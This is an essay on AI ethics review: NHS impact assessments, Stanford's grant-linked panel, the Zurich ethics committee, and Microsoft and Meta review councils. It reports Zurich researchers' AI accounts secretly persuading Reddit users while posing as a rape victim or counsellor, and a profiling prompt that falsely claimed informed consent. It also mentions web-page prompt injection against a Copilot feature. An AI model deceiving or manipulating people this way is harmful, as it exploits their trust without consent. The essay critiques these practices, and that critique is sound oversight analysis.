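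The Joint Commission (2026) turned the guidance into a voluntary certification on 1 June 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, any healthcare organisation can apply, and the programme doesn't validate individual products. A committee can therefore treat a certificate as evidence that a hospital has a process for reviewing AI tools, but not as evidence about a particular tool.

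### The NHS impact assessment

England's National Health Service (NHS) planned to review AI projects at a different point, when developers asked for data. In 2022 it was proposing a National Medical Imaging Platform, a collection of scans for companies and academics to use in training and testing their systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposed a seven-stage process that applicants would complete before receiving any images. In the accompanying *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022), applicants first complete a written exercise on their project's possible effects, then attend a workshop with patients and members of the public. A committee then decides whether to grant access, and the assessment is made public. The guide also provides for further assessment as the project develops.

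This design would have avoided two weaknesses of IRB review. Because the committee would have controlled something developers needed, it could have made private companies undergo review even if their work did not count as research on human subjects. Lay people would also have questioned the developers in person, instead of only reading their answers, while the developers could still change their plans fairly easily.

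The government announced a pilot that would cover the planned platform and an existing collection of chest scans from Covid-19 patients, according to UKAuthority's *NHS to pilot algorithmic impact assessments for healthcare AI*. Slides from October 2022 in Ipsos' *NHS AI Lab Dialogue* (2022) date the start of the trial to spring 2022. The programme behind it, the NHS AI Lab, ran from 2019 to 2024 with £143.5 million in funding, according to *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, states that the programme has finished but still describes the assessment as "being trialled".

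No results from the trial appear to be public. The NHS may have scaled back the trial or not written it up, so this doesn't mean the assessment failed. Even a short report on how many applicants changed their projects after the workshops, and what they changed, would have been some of the best evidence available on what lay reviewers can do.

NHS hospitals face much the same difficulty as American ones. *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence* (Mozaffar, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 85 people connected with the AI Lab and a review of 1,021 of its documents. It found that many NHS organisations lack the capacity to assess AI products independently. Yet one interviewee on the buying side said that every organisation considering a product wants to run its own local evaluation, which frustrates companies that have already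 been through one elsewhere. The interviewee conceded that local evaluation "might be the right thing to do".

Hospitals could share some of that work. One expert team could examine how a vendor divided its data between training and testing, and every hospital could rely on the team's findings. But each hospital would still have to find out how well the model performs on its own patients. It couldn't do that in a review at the data-access stage, because the finished model wouldn't exist yet.

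## University boards: the Stanford review and the Zurich experiment

Reviewers can withhold grant money as well as data. Since 2020, Stanford University has required researchers to complete an ethics review before they receive grants from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which runs a large AI grant programme. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe this Ethics and Society Review in *ESR*. A faculty panel examines each proposal for possible harm to society, including the long-range effects that IRBs must leave aside. Stanford has published figures on these reviews. At the University of Zurich, a faculty ethics committee could not withhold funding from a team that secretly tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users from late 2024. The committee became widely known through this one study, which went wrong.

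### How the Stanford review works

Researchers submit a statement with their grant proposal, usually one to several pages long. In the first part, they describe the project's risks to the society it concerns, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. In the second part, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The panel added the second part because early applicants tended to name a problem and then argue that it was unlikely.

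HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panellists read each one. One represents the proposal's broad field, such as medicine or engineering, and another brings a different perspective. Each panellist scores the proposal from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned), and the researchers never see the scores. The panellists also write comments on the risks, the proposed principles and whether the design follows them.

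The panel then meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. It recommends some projects for funding straight away and asks the other teams to respond to its comments. One of the panel's chairs handles this exchange so that panellists can stay anonymous to the colleagues they criticise. If emails don't settle the matter, the chair can arrange a meeting. HAI makes the final decision, so the panel has no formal veto, but the delay in funding gives researchers a strong reason to answer.

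One of the larger proposals was for an AI tutoring system. The panel asked whether schools would use it to replace teachers and whose data would train it. It also asked whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on the students easiest to engage and neglect those likely to drop out. In response, the researchers committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present, testing it on diverse groups, and consulting experts on educational equity. The panel accepted these commitments.

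The question about dropouts is a good one, and asking it takes some understanding of how such systems learn. A sociologist could have thought of it, but someone who has trained a model to maximise a reward would think of it more readily. Bernstein and colleagues don't say who raised it.

Another team planned to build sensors that detect stress at work. In its first statement, the team promised little more than to take privacy seriously, and the panel asked for specific design features. The team then explained how it would protect the study's data, but not what should happen once companies could buy the technology. The researchers eventually promised to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper from the project, and the panel recommended funding. Any careful reader could have seen that the first statement was vague. The remedy looks weak, though, because employers who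 want to monitor staff can ignore what the papers say about privacy.

### The first year

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist wanted to veto several. The researchers may have dealt with every serious problem, or the panel may have been reluctant to oppose colleagues' projects.

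On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised at least one issue that the researchers had not mentioned. This is decent evidence that outside readers broaden the discussion, but weaker evidence that they can tell good projects from bad ones. The panel raised new issues almost as often on the proposals it passed at once (18 of 25, or 72%) as on those it sent back (eight of ten, or 80%), which we would expect if a thoughtful reader can find something to add to nearly any AI proposal. Nobody checked how many of the 26 projects had a real defect.

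Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey afterwards, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford's web page *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so it is unclear whether a majority of researchers would say the same. The interval fits 26 answers, which suggests that a few projects had more than one respondent. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those whose proposals had passed immediately would do so only if the funder required it.

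Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects gave a more modest picture. Only four could name a concrete change to their research, and two of them described significant changes. In one case, an engineering team studying well-being in buildings was reorganising its research around privacy after what one member called a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to affect their work. Five saw no effect. The last interviewee thought the panel's comments could have changed the design, but the team had already collected its data.

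Some of the benefit came before the panel read anything. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking of "bad ways of using this technology" because its members didn't want the panel to catch them overlooking an obvious harm. A reviewer probably doesn't need technical skill to have this effect, as long as the researchers care what the reviewer thinks.

These results don't show what a non-technical committee could achieve, because computer scientists sat on the panel and one of them co-chaired it. Most members came from other fields, such as philosophy, history, sociology and medicine, though some of them may also have had training in statistics. But under the rule for assigning readers, an engineering proposal would normally go to someone who knew engineering. Bernstein and colleagues don't report which issues the technical members raised.

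The outcomes are also based on researchers' perceptions. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had skipped the review, or checked whether the finished systems did less harm. Although 73% of respondents thought the review had made public criticism less likely, this is a forecast by people with a stake in it. People outside the panel and the funding programme conducted the interviews, which may have encouraged frankness. But some participants had chosen the grant programme partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive to it.

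### What the panel rarely raised

Bernstein and colleagues also sorted the risks in the 35 seed proposals by type. The table separates risks that researchers named in their statements from those that panellists added.

| Type of risk | Proposals where researchers named it | Proposals where panellists added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Too little involvement of affected people | 13 | 8 |
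| Deliberate misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Privacy | 4 | 1 |
| Tool or user error | 2 | 4 |
| Methods and scientific merit | 1 | 2 |

The panellists were most useful on harm to particular groups, such as poorer people who can't use a tool because of technical barriers. They added this risk to 11 proposals, while researchers had named it themselves in seven. But the possibility that the tool would fail, or that users would misread its output, came up in at most six of the 35 proposals, and problems with methods in at most three.

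The panel had good reasons to leave these subjects alone. HAI had already judged the proposals' merit, and nobody can measure the error rate of a system that doesn't exist yet. Panellists also disagreed about when a flaw in methods becomes an ethical problem. In sociology it can be one, because incorrect findings may lead to harmful policies. The same argument applies to a medical model that looks accurate only because its developers tested it badly. Stanford's division of labour may be sensible, but because of it the first-year figures provide very little evidence about whether a mixed panel can find technical defects.

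In November 2024, scholars from the review and from HAI wrote to the US National Science Foundation. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the panel had by then worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. The most common risks were bias (80% of HAI projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequities (60%). Erosion of privacy arose in 45% and the exclusion of affected communities in 26%.

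Errors by the tool came up in 34% of projects and user error in 23%, so both topics seem to have become more common since the first year. One likely reason is that researchers now have to consider what could go wrong if the model or tool malfunctions in use. The comparison is rough because the projects have also changed and the later figures may not separate researchers' concerns from panellists'.

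The submission describes one case in which the review had a lasting effect. A team was developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and the examples in the prompt helped them realise that someone could use it to design poisons. They proposed to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel urged them to do more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel for advice. This led the panel to develop a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

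But the submission doesn't report how many proposals the panel sent back over the five years, what their teams changed, or whether any project caused harm later. Some of this would be easy to find out. For example, one first-year team promised to test its models for interpreting satellite and similar images around the world, especially in Africa. Someone could check the team's later papers for those results. The stress-sensing team's promise about its papers would be just as easy to check.

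### Open prompts and specific questions

The panel's first prompt was short because HAI had limited its length. It gave researchers some examples but largely left them to decide which risks to discuss. In the interviews, four researchers mainly recommended making the prompt more specific. One engineer summarized the prompt as "what do you think is wrong?" and found it very hard to find flaws in their own project. The engineer would have preferred questions such as "does your thing discriminate on a protected characteristic?"

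The complaint is reasonable, because people who answer an open question will mostly describe risks they already know about. But some researchers do ask others. One psychologist learned about some implications of the project's AI work by discussing the statement with a colleague on the team.

More specific prompts also have drawbacks. A social scientist who wanted more help than "a blank page" also worried that statements would become "template-y", and thought that having to write a page usefully forced people to think. Bernstein and colleagues feared that too much formality would turn the review into bureaucracy and leave too little room for each project's peculiarities.

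One exchange shows the value of that room. Panellists asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living near an ice sheet doesn't mean a community's sea level is affected more than elsewhere, and the panel dropped the question. The researcher appreciated this, and contrasted it with having to invent "some sort of answer" for a form. But an open process doesn't always feel like a conversation. An engineer who went through several rounds described the last as "a little bit like busy work", because the questions weren't going to change the research.

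The engineer's suggested question is specific, but researchers would probably answer it with a confident "no" or a vague promise, because they can't know whether a system will discriminate before they have built it. Asking for the largest gap in accuracy they would accept between groups would at least commit them to a particular test, even if they copied the answer from an earlier application.

Stanford has moved towards more specific prompts. Its second-year instructions listed the issues panellists raised most often, with sample principles and research designs. The later template also covers whose interests a project represents and whose it excludes. Bernstein and colleagues suspected that many researchers who asked for more guidance hadn't spent time reading the existing guidance, so longer instructions may help less than questions they have to answer.

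A committee could also have researchers answer the open question before showing them the specific ones. It would then learn which risks they had recognised unaided and still cover the ones they had missed. Answering both would take researchers more time, and nearly all the interviewees said that a more burdensome process would put them off.

### The experiment on Reddit

The Zurich researchers ran their study on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written replies, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They measured success by "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reported that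 the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters by this measure. The researchers had not told the users, the forum's moderators or Reddit about the study.

Some of the accounts claimed identities that made their arguments more persuasive. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among them. The researchers also had a separate AI model infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for that model, in which the researchers falsely claimed that the users had "provided informed consent" and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

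The researchers argued that the study would have been impossible if they had disclosed the AI. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

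### What the committee was told, and what it advised

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in 2024. A university spokeswoman, Melanie Nyfeler, told The Washington Post (2025) that the project was about whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussions, and that one of its four studies would use chatbots in "online forums and subreddits". So the committee knew that chatbots would talk to people on Reddit. Nyfeler's description does not mention invented identities or profiling, so it is unclear whether the committee knew about those.

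The university told 404 Media that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and had given the researchers three pieces of advice:

- They should justify their approach better.
- They should inform participants as much as possible.
- They should comply fully with the platform's rules.

The second item was open to interpretation, since the researchers could argue that telling participants anything beforehand would have ruined the experiment. That argument would not apply to telling them afterwards. The third item allowed no exceptions, and the researchers broke the forum's rules anyway.

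They could do this because the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force. Its rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), allow it to give a positive, conditionally positive or negative opinion, but don't provide for monitoring a study or penalising researchers who ignore the advice. Swiss law requires researchers who study diseases or how the human body works, for example by collecting saliva from volunteers, to apply to a cantonal committee, which is an outside body with a legal mandate. A Zurich team that secretly tries to change people's political opinions may need only its own faculty's advice.

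### What changed afterwards

The moderators complained to the university and later published the reply they received. It said that the committee had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But it also described the project's insights as important and its risks, such as trauma, as "minimal". The moderators had asked for publication to be blocked, which the reply called disproportionate and outside the committee's remit.

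But within days, after wide press coverage, the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish and that it would investigate the study and the committee's assessment of it. The committee intended to adopt a stricter review process and to coordinate with online communities before similar experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands.

The committee's later forms cover online communities, but they don't clearly make the process stricter. Before collecting data, Zurich researchers fill in a checklist to decide whether to apply for review. The current version, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), includes a question about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or community. What appears to be an earlier version, the Ethikkommission, Philosophische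 Fakultät's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022), has no such question. It does include questions about deception and about people who take part without knowing it, so the Reddit study should already have triggered at least two "yes" answers.

| | 2022 checklist | 2026 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Participation without knowledge or consent | Included | Included |
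| Deliberate deception | Included | Included |
| Norms of platforms and communities | Not included | Included |
| Consequence of a "yes" answer | Researchers must apply for approval | The committee recommends that they apply for registration |

The notes to the new question say that researchers often need to work with representatives of the community but don't always have to follow the community's rules, provided they weigh the ethical consequences carefully and justify any departure. This is more permissive than the advice the Reddit team received, which was to comply fully. It also resembles the team's defence that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The wording may suit some legitimate research, such as a study of a platform whose owners ban all outside research. The change could have come at any time between 2022 and 2026, so it may not be a response to the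 Reddit case.

Other guidance, if followed, would have ruled out much of what the researchers did. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025) requires researchers who deceive participants to tell them so immediately after collecting the data. If they collect data covertly, they must also get each person's written consent before using it.

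### Knowledge, powers and follow-up

A lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this failure. Before the experiment started, the committee had identified the weak justification, the lack of information for participants and the need to respect the platform's rules, none of which required knowing how a language model works. Critics later raised much the same objections.

But the committee may not have foreseen how the chatbots would behave. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, told Horizons that she would have required the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing at which participants could withdraw their data. She admitted that she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. In her view, this behaviour probably meant the study was no longer low-risk.

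Someone who works with language models would have been more likely to expect it, since a model told to be persuasive may well invent a personal story. A lay member could have spotted the same risk by asking who the accounts would claim to be. Seeing the researchers' prompts would also have helped, because they are written in plain English and anyone can see that a sentence about informed consent is false. The committee already wants applicants to attach their questionnaires and study materials, and it could ask for their prompts too.

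In other respects, the committee seems to want less detail. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) advises applicants not to attach detailed scientific descriptions, because the review covers only minimum ethical requirements and the treatment of participants. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but in an AI experiment the way the system works can determine how it treats participants. The committee also depends heavily on what applicants choose to mention. The University of Jena in Germany acknowledges in the notes to its own ethics questionnaire that its committee can judge only from the information researchers provide, so researchers have the duty to identify serious ethical problems.

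The committee's lack of power seems to have mattered more. It gave clear advice on the platform's rules, but the researchers did not follow it. A US IRB could have withheld approval until they changed the plan, and Stanford's panel could have held up their funding. A team that considers its work important enough to break one set of rules might still have broken another, but it would have risked much more than criticism.

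The committee also had no reliable way to learn what the researchers did with its advice. Its rules allow a group of related studies to share one application, even if some details are still undecided. This project, with its four studies, could have used a group application, though the university didn't say in its statements whether it did. Under the 2025 guidance, researchers with a group application must return to the committee only if a change in their plans turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes", and they judge this themselves. A team that has already answered "yes" to deception could therefore make the deception much worse without a new review, unless it decided that the change also raised a different problem, such as psychological harm.

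Stanford's review has a similar weakness after the money is released. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask researchers in their annual grant reports whether their projects had changed, so the panel could follow up each year. The answers would still be self-reports, though the panel could compare them with the researchers' original commitments.

Zurich's committee could do more with the powers it has. Its opinion isn't binding, but some funders and journals require one, so researchers often have a reason to want it. According to the 2025 tips, a registration with conditions takes effect only once the researchers have met them. The committee could make the moderators' written permission one of those conditions, which any member could check by reading an email.

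## Corporate review councils: company reports, leaks and resignations

Zurich's committee recognised several problems with the Reddit study, and the researchers went ahead anyway. Reviews inside companies can fail in the same way, so a scandal doesn't prove that the reviewers lacked technical knowledge. They may have missed the risk, accepted it because they thought harm was unlikely or for some other reason, or objected and been overruled by someone more senior. Training in machine learning could help with a missed risk, but only if the reviewers had the facts and didn't understand them. It wouldn't stop a company from ignoring its council's objections.

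Outsiders struggle to distinguish these failures because companies seldom publish what their councils discuss. Most of the evidence comes from company reports, leaks and resignations, and each is biased. Companies write reports partly to reassure customers and regulators, so they tend to describe reviews that worked. People usually leak documents because they think something has gone wrong, and journalists rarely hear about a product that a council quietly stopped. Members who resign in public explain only the advice that the company rejected. These sources can't show what share of problems councils catch, but they sometimes show who knew what before a product went into use.

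### How Microsoft sorts its AI projects

Microsoft relies on its teams' written answers to decide which AI projects need closer review. Teams complete an impact assessment in which they consider, among other things, which uses customers should avoid. In Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to the OECD, the company explains that teams must notify its Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use" and then take extra steps. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a use is sensitive if the system's foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of the following:

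- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as when a system sets priorities for access to healthcare
- significant physical or psychological injury, as when a system gives safety alerts in a factory
- a restriction of human rights, as when cameras in public places could discourage people from assembling

Someone with no technical training could apply these criteria to most products. But the team building the product applies them first, and it can report only the misuses it foresees.

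Microsoft also puts generative AI products through a separate intake. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit their product. Microsoft revised the sorting rules in the past year, partly to help non-experts understand a product's initial level of risk, and added quality checks on the results.

From July 2025 to June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and more than 450 sensitive uses. The company has handled over 1,900 sensitive uses since 2019, so roughly a quarter came in that year. More than 30% of the year's sensitive uses involved agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) or similar products, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers.

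These figures show the reviewers' workload, but not how many proposals they refused or changed, or how many sensitive uses the intake questions missed. Microsoft could estimate how many were missed by having specialists re-examine a random sample of the products the software had rated lowest-risk.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Council includes technical leaders. The company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, which is made up of vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. Microsoft also has a red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses and carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Reviewers can therefore ask colleagues to test a claim, which few IRBs can do. If Microsoft's review process works well, that will be evidence for combining a questionnaire with specialists and tests, not for relying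 on a questionnaire alone.

### Products that Microsoft refused or changed

Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. One refusal became public in April 2019, when Microsoft president Brad Smith said the company had turned down a Californian law-enforcement agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. He said the software was trained mostly on pictures of white men, so it would lead officers to stop innocent women and minorities too often.

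This risk was technical, because somebody had to know that error rates differed between groups and work out what that would mean for people the police stopped. By contrast, when Microsoft decided in 2022 to withdraw software meant to infer emotions from faces, a large part of its reasoning was that experts don't agree on what emotions are or whether faces reveal them reliably. A psychologist could have raised that objection without knowing how the software worked.

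Reviews also change products without stopping them. Microsoft published a case study of Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on websites. The team identified privacy risks and the risk that hidden instructions on a web page could hijack the feature. It staged realistic attacks, added safeguards and first released the feature as a preview with user controls. Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and a team might have taken some of these steps without a formal review. Still, the refusals and changes are a reason not to judge corporate review only by its scandals.

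### The Israeli military's phone recordings

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls. Sources in the unit said it had used the recordings to identify bombing targets in Gaza.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work with the Israeli military and said in May 2025 that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in the conflict. According to The Guardian's *Microsoft investigates Israeli military's use of Azure cloud storage* (2025), that finding relied in part on assurances from staff in Israel. After the August report, some executives at headquarters doubted what those staff had told them and could not verify all of it.

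In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees on 25 September that a second review had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's report, including records of how much Azure storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. The reviewers had searched financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the ministry's files, which Microsoft's privacy commitments barred them from opening. Smith credited the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

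It is disputed who at Microsoft saw the risk. The company maintains that its executives did not know the unit was storing intercepted calls. The leaked files show that senior executives knew in 2021 that the unit planned to move large amounts of classified intelligence into Azure. According to the original investigation, republished by AURDIP as *‘A million calls an hour’*, the unit's commander does not appear to have mentioned phone calls to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and referred instead to "sensitive workloads". But documents suggest that Microsoft's engineers understood the data would include audio files, and some staff in Israel appear to have known more.

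If this account is right, employees saw the risk, but the information did not reach the people who could stop the project. A machine-learning expert at headquarters would have made little difference, because anyone can understand the objection to storing a population's phone calls. The executives also took a risk by accepting secret intelligence data that they had agreed not to inspect. Neither Smith's message nor the company's final summary mentions a sensitive-use review of the project, so the case doesn't show whether such a review would have caught the problem.

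The first review accepted assurances from staff close to the customer, while the second checked storage records. A lay member of a committee that relies on self-reports may not know how much storage is normal, but can insist that somebody compare what a project's staff say with records those staff did not write.

In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised better review of national-security work before it signs contracts and described a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. That channel addresses the apparent failure quite directly. The summary also contains some evidence of earlier restraint. In the weeks after the attacks of 7 October 2023, Microsoft approved some of the Israeli government's requests for emergency help in rescuing hostages and denied others, though the summary gives no numbers.

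Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the September decision an important first step and urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation and wants Microsoft to go further, but its criticism of the timing is hard to dismiss, since the company acted only after the press had done much of the investigating. The remedy was also limited, because the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, according to public reports that Microsoft cites.

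### Automated decisions at Meta

Meta has gone further than Microsoft in letting software act on questionnaire answers. For years, its human reviewers checked most new features for risks to privacy and children and for the potential to spread harmful content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements for addressing them. The team would confirm that it had met those requirements before launch. People would review only projects that involved new risks or whose teams wanted more feedback.

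Meta told NPR it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human experts for new and complex issues, but the documents showed it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later called parts of the coverage "unfortunate mischaracterizations". He told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", but confirmed that the process uses a questionnaire and gives an instant decision. He said people write the rules in advance, the system applies them, and staff handle any issue the system flags or the rules don't cover.

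The two accounts differ less than they seem to. People may decide, for example, how long any new product can keep users' data, and software may then apply that rule to thousands of products. This is sensible for routine requirements, and probably more consistent than relying on each reviewer's memory. It has the same weakness as the University of Michigan's form, where applicants' own answers determine whether further questions appear. A team that doesn't realise teenagers will use its feature in a harmful way may give answers that prevent the feature from being reviewed by people who would have realised.

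Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most engineers and product managers "are not privacy experts" and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. He also said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. NPR reported that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger left before the new system started and NPR's other critics were anonymous, so their comments are better evidence about the staff's incentives than about the system's errors. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable and thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people checked it.

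Meta has since expanded the system. *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, an article in The Week (2025), reported that the company had cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation as it automated most manual assessments. Michel Protti, who runs the programme, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year and that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy. The software also fills in parts of the forms and looks for problems in product proposals and in code as engineers write it.

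Scanning code could improve on a questionnaire, because the software can find a problem that the team didn't know about or didn't mention. Pre-filled answers save time, but a busy team may accept a wrong answer that it would never have written itself. Protti says the results "are clear" but gives no figures for missed risks or false alarms.

Meta could estimate how often its system approves defective products by having specialists examine a fairly small random sample. If 1% of approved products had a serious defect, a sample of 300 would contain three on average, with only about a 5% chance of containing none. Meta told NPR that it was already auditing automated decisions. Such audits would be informative if the auditors examined the products themselves, but much less so if they only reread the questionnaire answers.

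The company has published measurements of this kind for a different task. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) evaluates RADAR, a system that scores changes to Meta's software for risk and approves the safer ones without waiting for a human reviewer. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. The changes it reviewed had to be undone a third as often as other changes and caused a fiftieth as many serious incidents. Much of that gap presumably exists because RADAR is meant to handle low-risk changes, so it doesn't prove that the system reviews better than people do. But it does suggest that RADAR can identify low-risk changes.

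Ethics review lacks the clear record of failures that exists for code. Faulty code often breaks something quickly, and engineers log the repair. If a recommendation feature makes some teenagers more anxious, the harm may take months to appear, and people may never trace it to the feature. Meta's results on code are therefore only weak evidence that automatic sorting works for social risks.

### The chatbot rules that Meta's staff approved

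In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News.

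Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. A representative called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", as PC Gamer reported, but did not comment on the rule that allowed demeaning statements about race.

The approvers may have read the passages and accepted them, perhaps because they were focused on where to draw a line for moderators and overlooked what it would permit. Or they may have approved the document without reading every example, which would fit Meta's claim of an error. Someone may also have objected and been overruled, though the published accounts contain no evidence of this. US senator Edward Markey, who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, called the inclusion of the passage about children "inexplicable".

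Whichever explanation is right, the approvers did not need to know how a language model works to judge the rules, which were in plain English. A parent with no technical training would have objected on first reading. The case is one of the better arguments for putting lay people on corporate councils, as long as they see the actual rules and examples and not a summary. An outsider might also have found it easier to object than the approvers, who were colleagues with a product to support.

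EPIC, a privacy campaign group, cites the chatbot rules in its criticism of Meta's automated reviews. It argues that software can't assess social risks because it doesn't understand who will use a product and in what context. The rules are weak evidence for that argument, because people approved them. Their approval suggests that keeping humans in a company's review process isn't enough to ensure good decisions.

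### What company researchers notice and don't say

Company reports and leaks leave out most of the people who build the technology. Between June and August 2023, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2025). They asked how the researchers dealt with possible harm to society from their work, and had them try a draft impact assessment.

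The researchers missed some risks because they misunderstood the question. All but two of the 25, including some who specialised in responsible AI, confused harm to society with research integrity or the welfare of study participants. A computational biologist and a researcher at a financial technology company at first saw no need for an assessment and could think only of malicious misuse. After working through the draft, both identified ways people could accidentally misuse their research. This supports the evidence from experiments with practitioners that good prompts broaden what people consider.

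Other researchers saw a risk and kept quiet. One junior researcher worried about how people, especially those under 18, might misuse a face-swapping algorithm, but didn't want to be "a buzz killer" when a manager was excited about it. Another said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising possible harms with their managers. A review council would assume that nobody had noticed such risks, although its own company's staff had. Better questions might not help, since the junior researcher could leave the worry off a form that the manager would read, but an anonymous channel like Microsoft's might help.

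At least nine of the 25 said colleagues had overlooked their advice on preventing harm. In one case, a development team added face recognition to tools for the company's own workers despite the researchers' guidelines. The team wanted a prototype as fast as possible and reported to a manager outside research, so its members could "basically ignore us", the researcher said. In another case, the product team had built a model into new features before the researchers published its limitations.

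Deng and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and did not interview the product teams, who might have had good reasons for rejecting some of the advice. The study can't show how common each kind of failure is. But the people who described being ignored were experts, and their expertise gave them no control over the product.

### Outside advisers at Google and Axon

Outside advisers should find it easier to speak up because they have no manager to please. In March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on difficult questions about AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. The episode shows that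 a company can abolish such a council quickly and that staff may reject advisers they had no part in choosing. It provides no evidence on whether such a council can find risks, because this one never reviewed anything.

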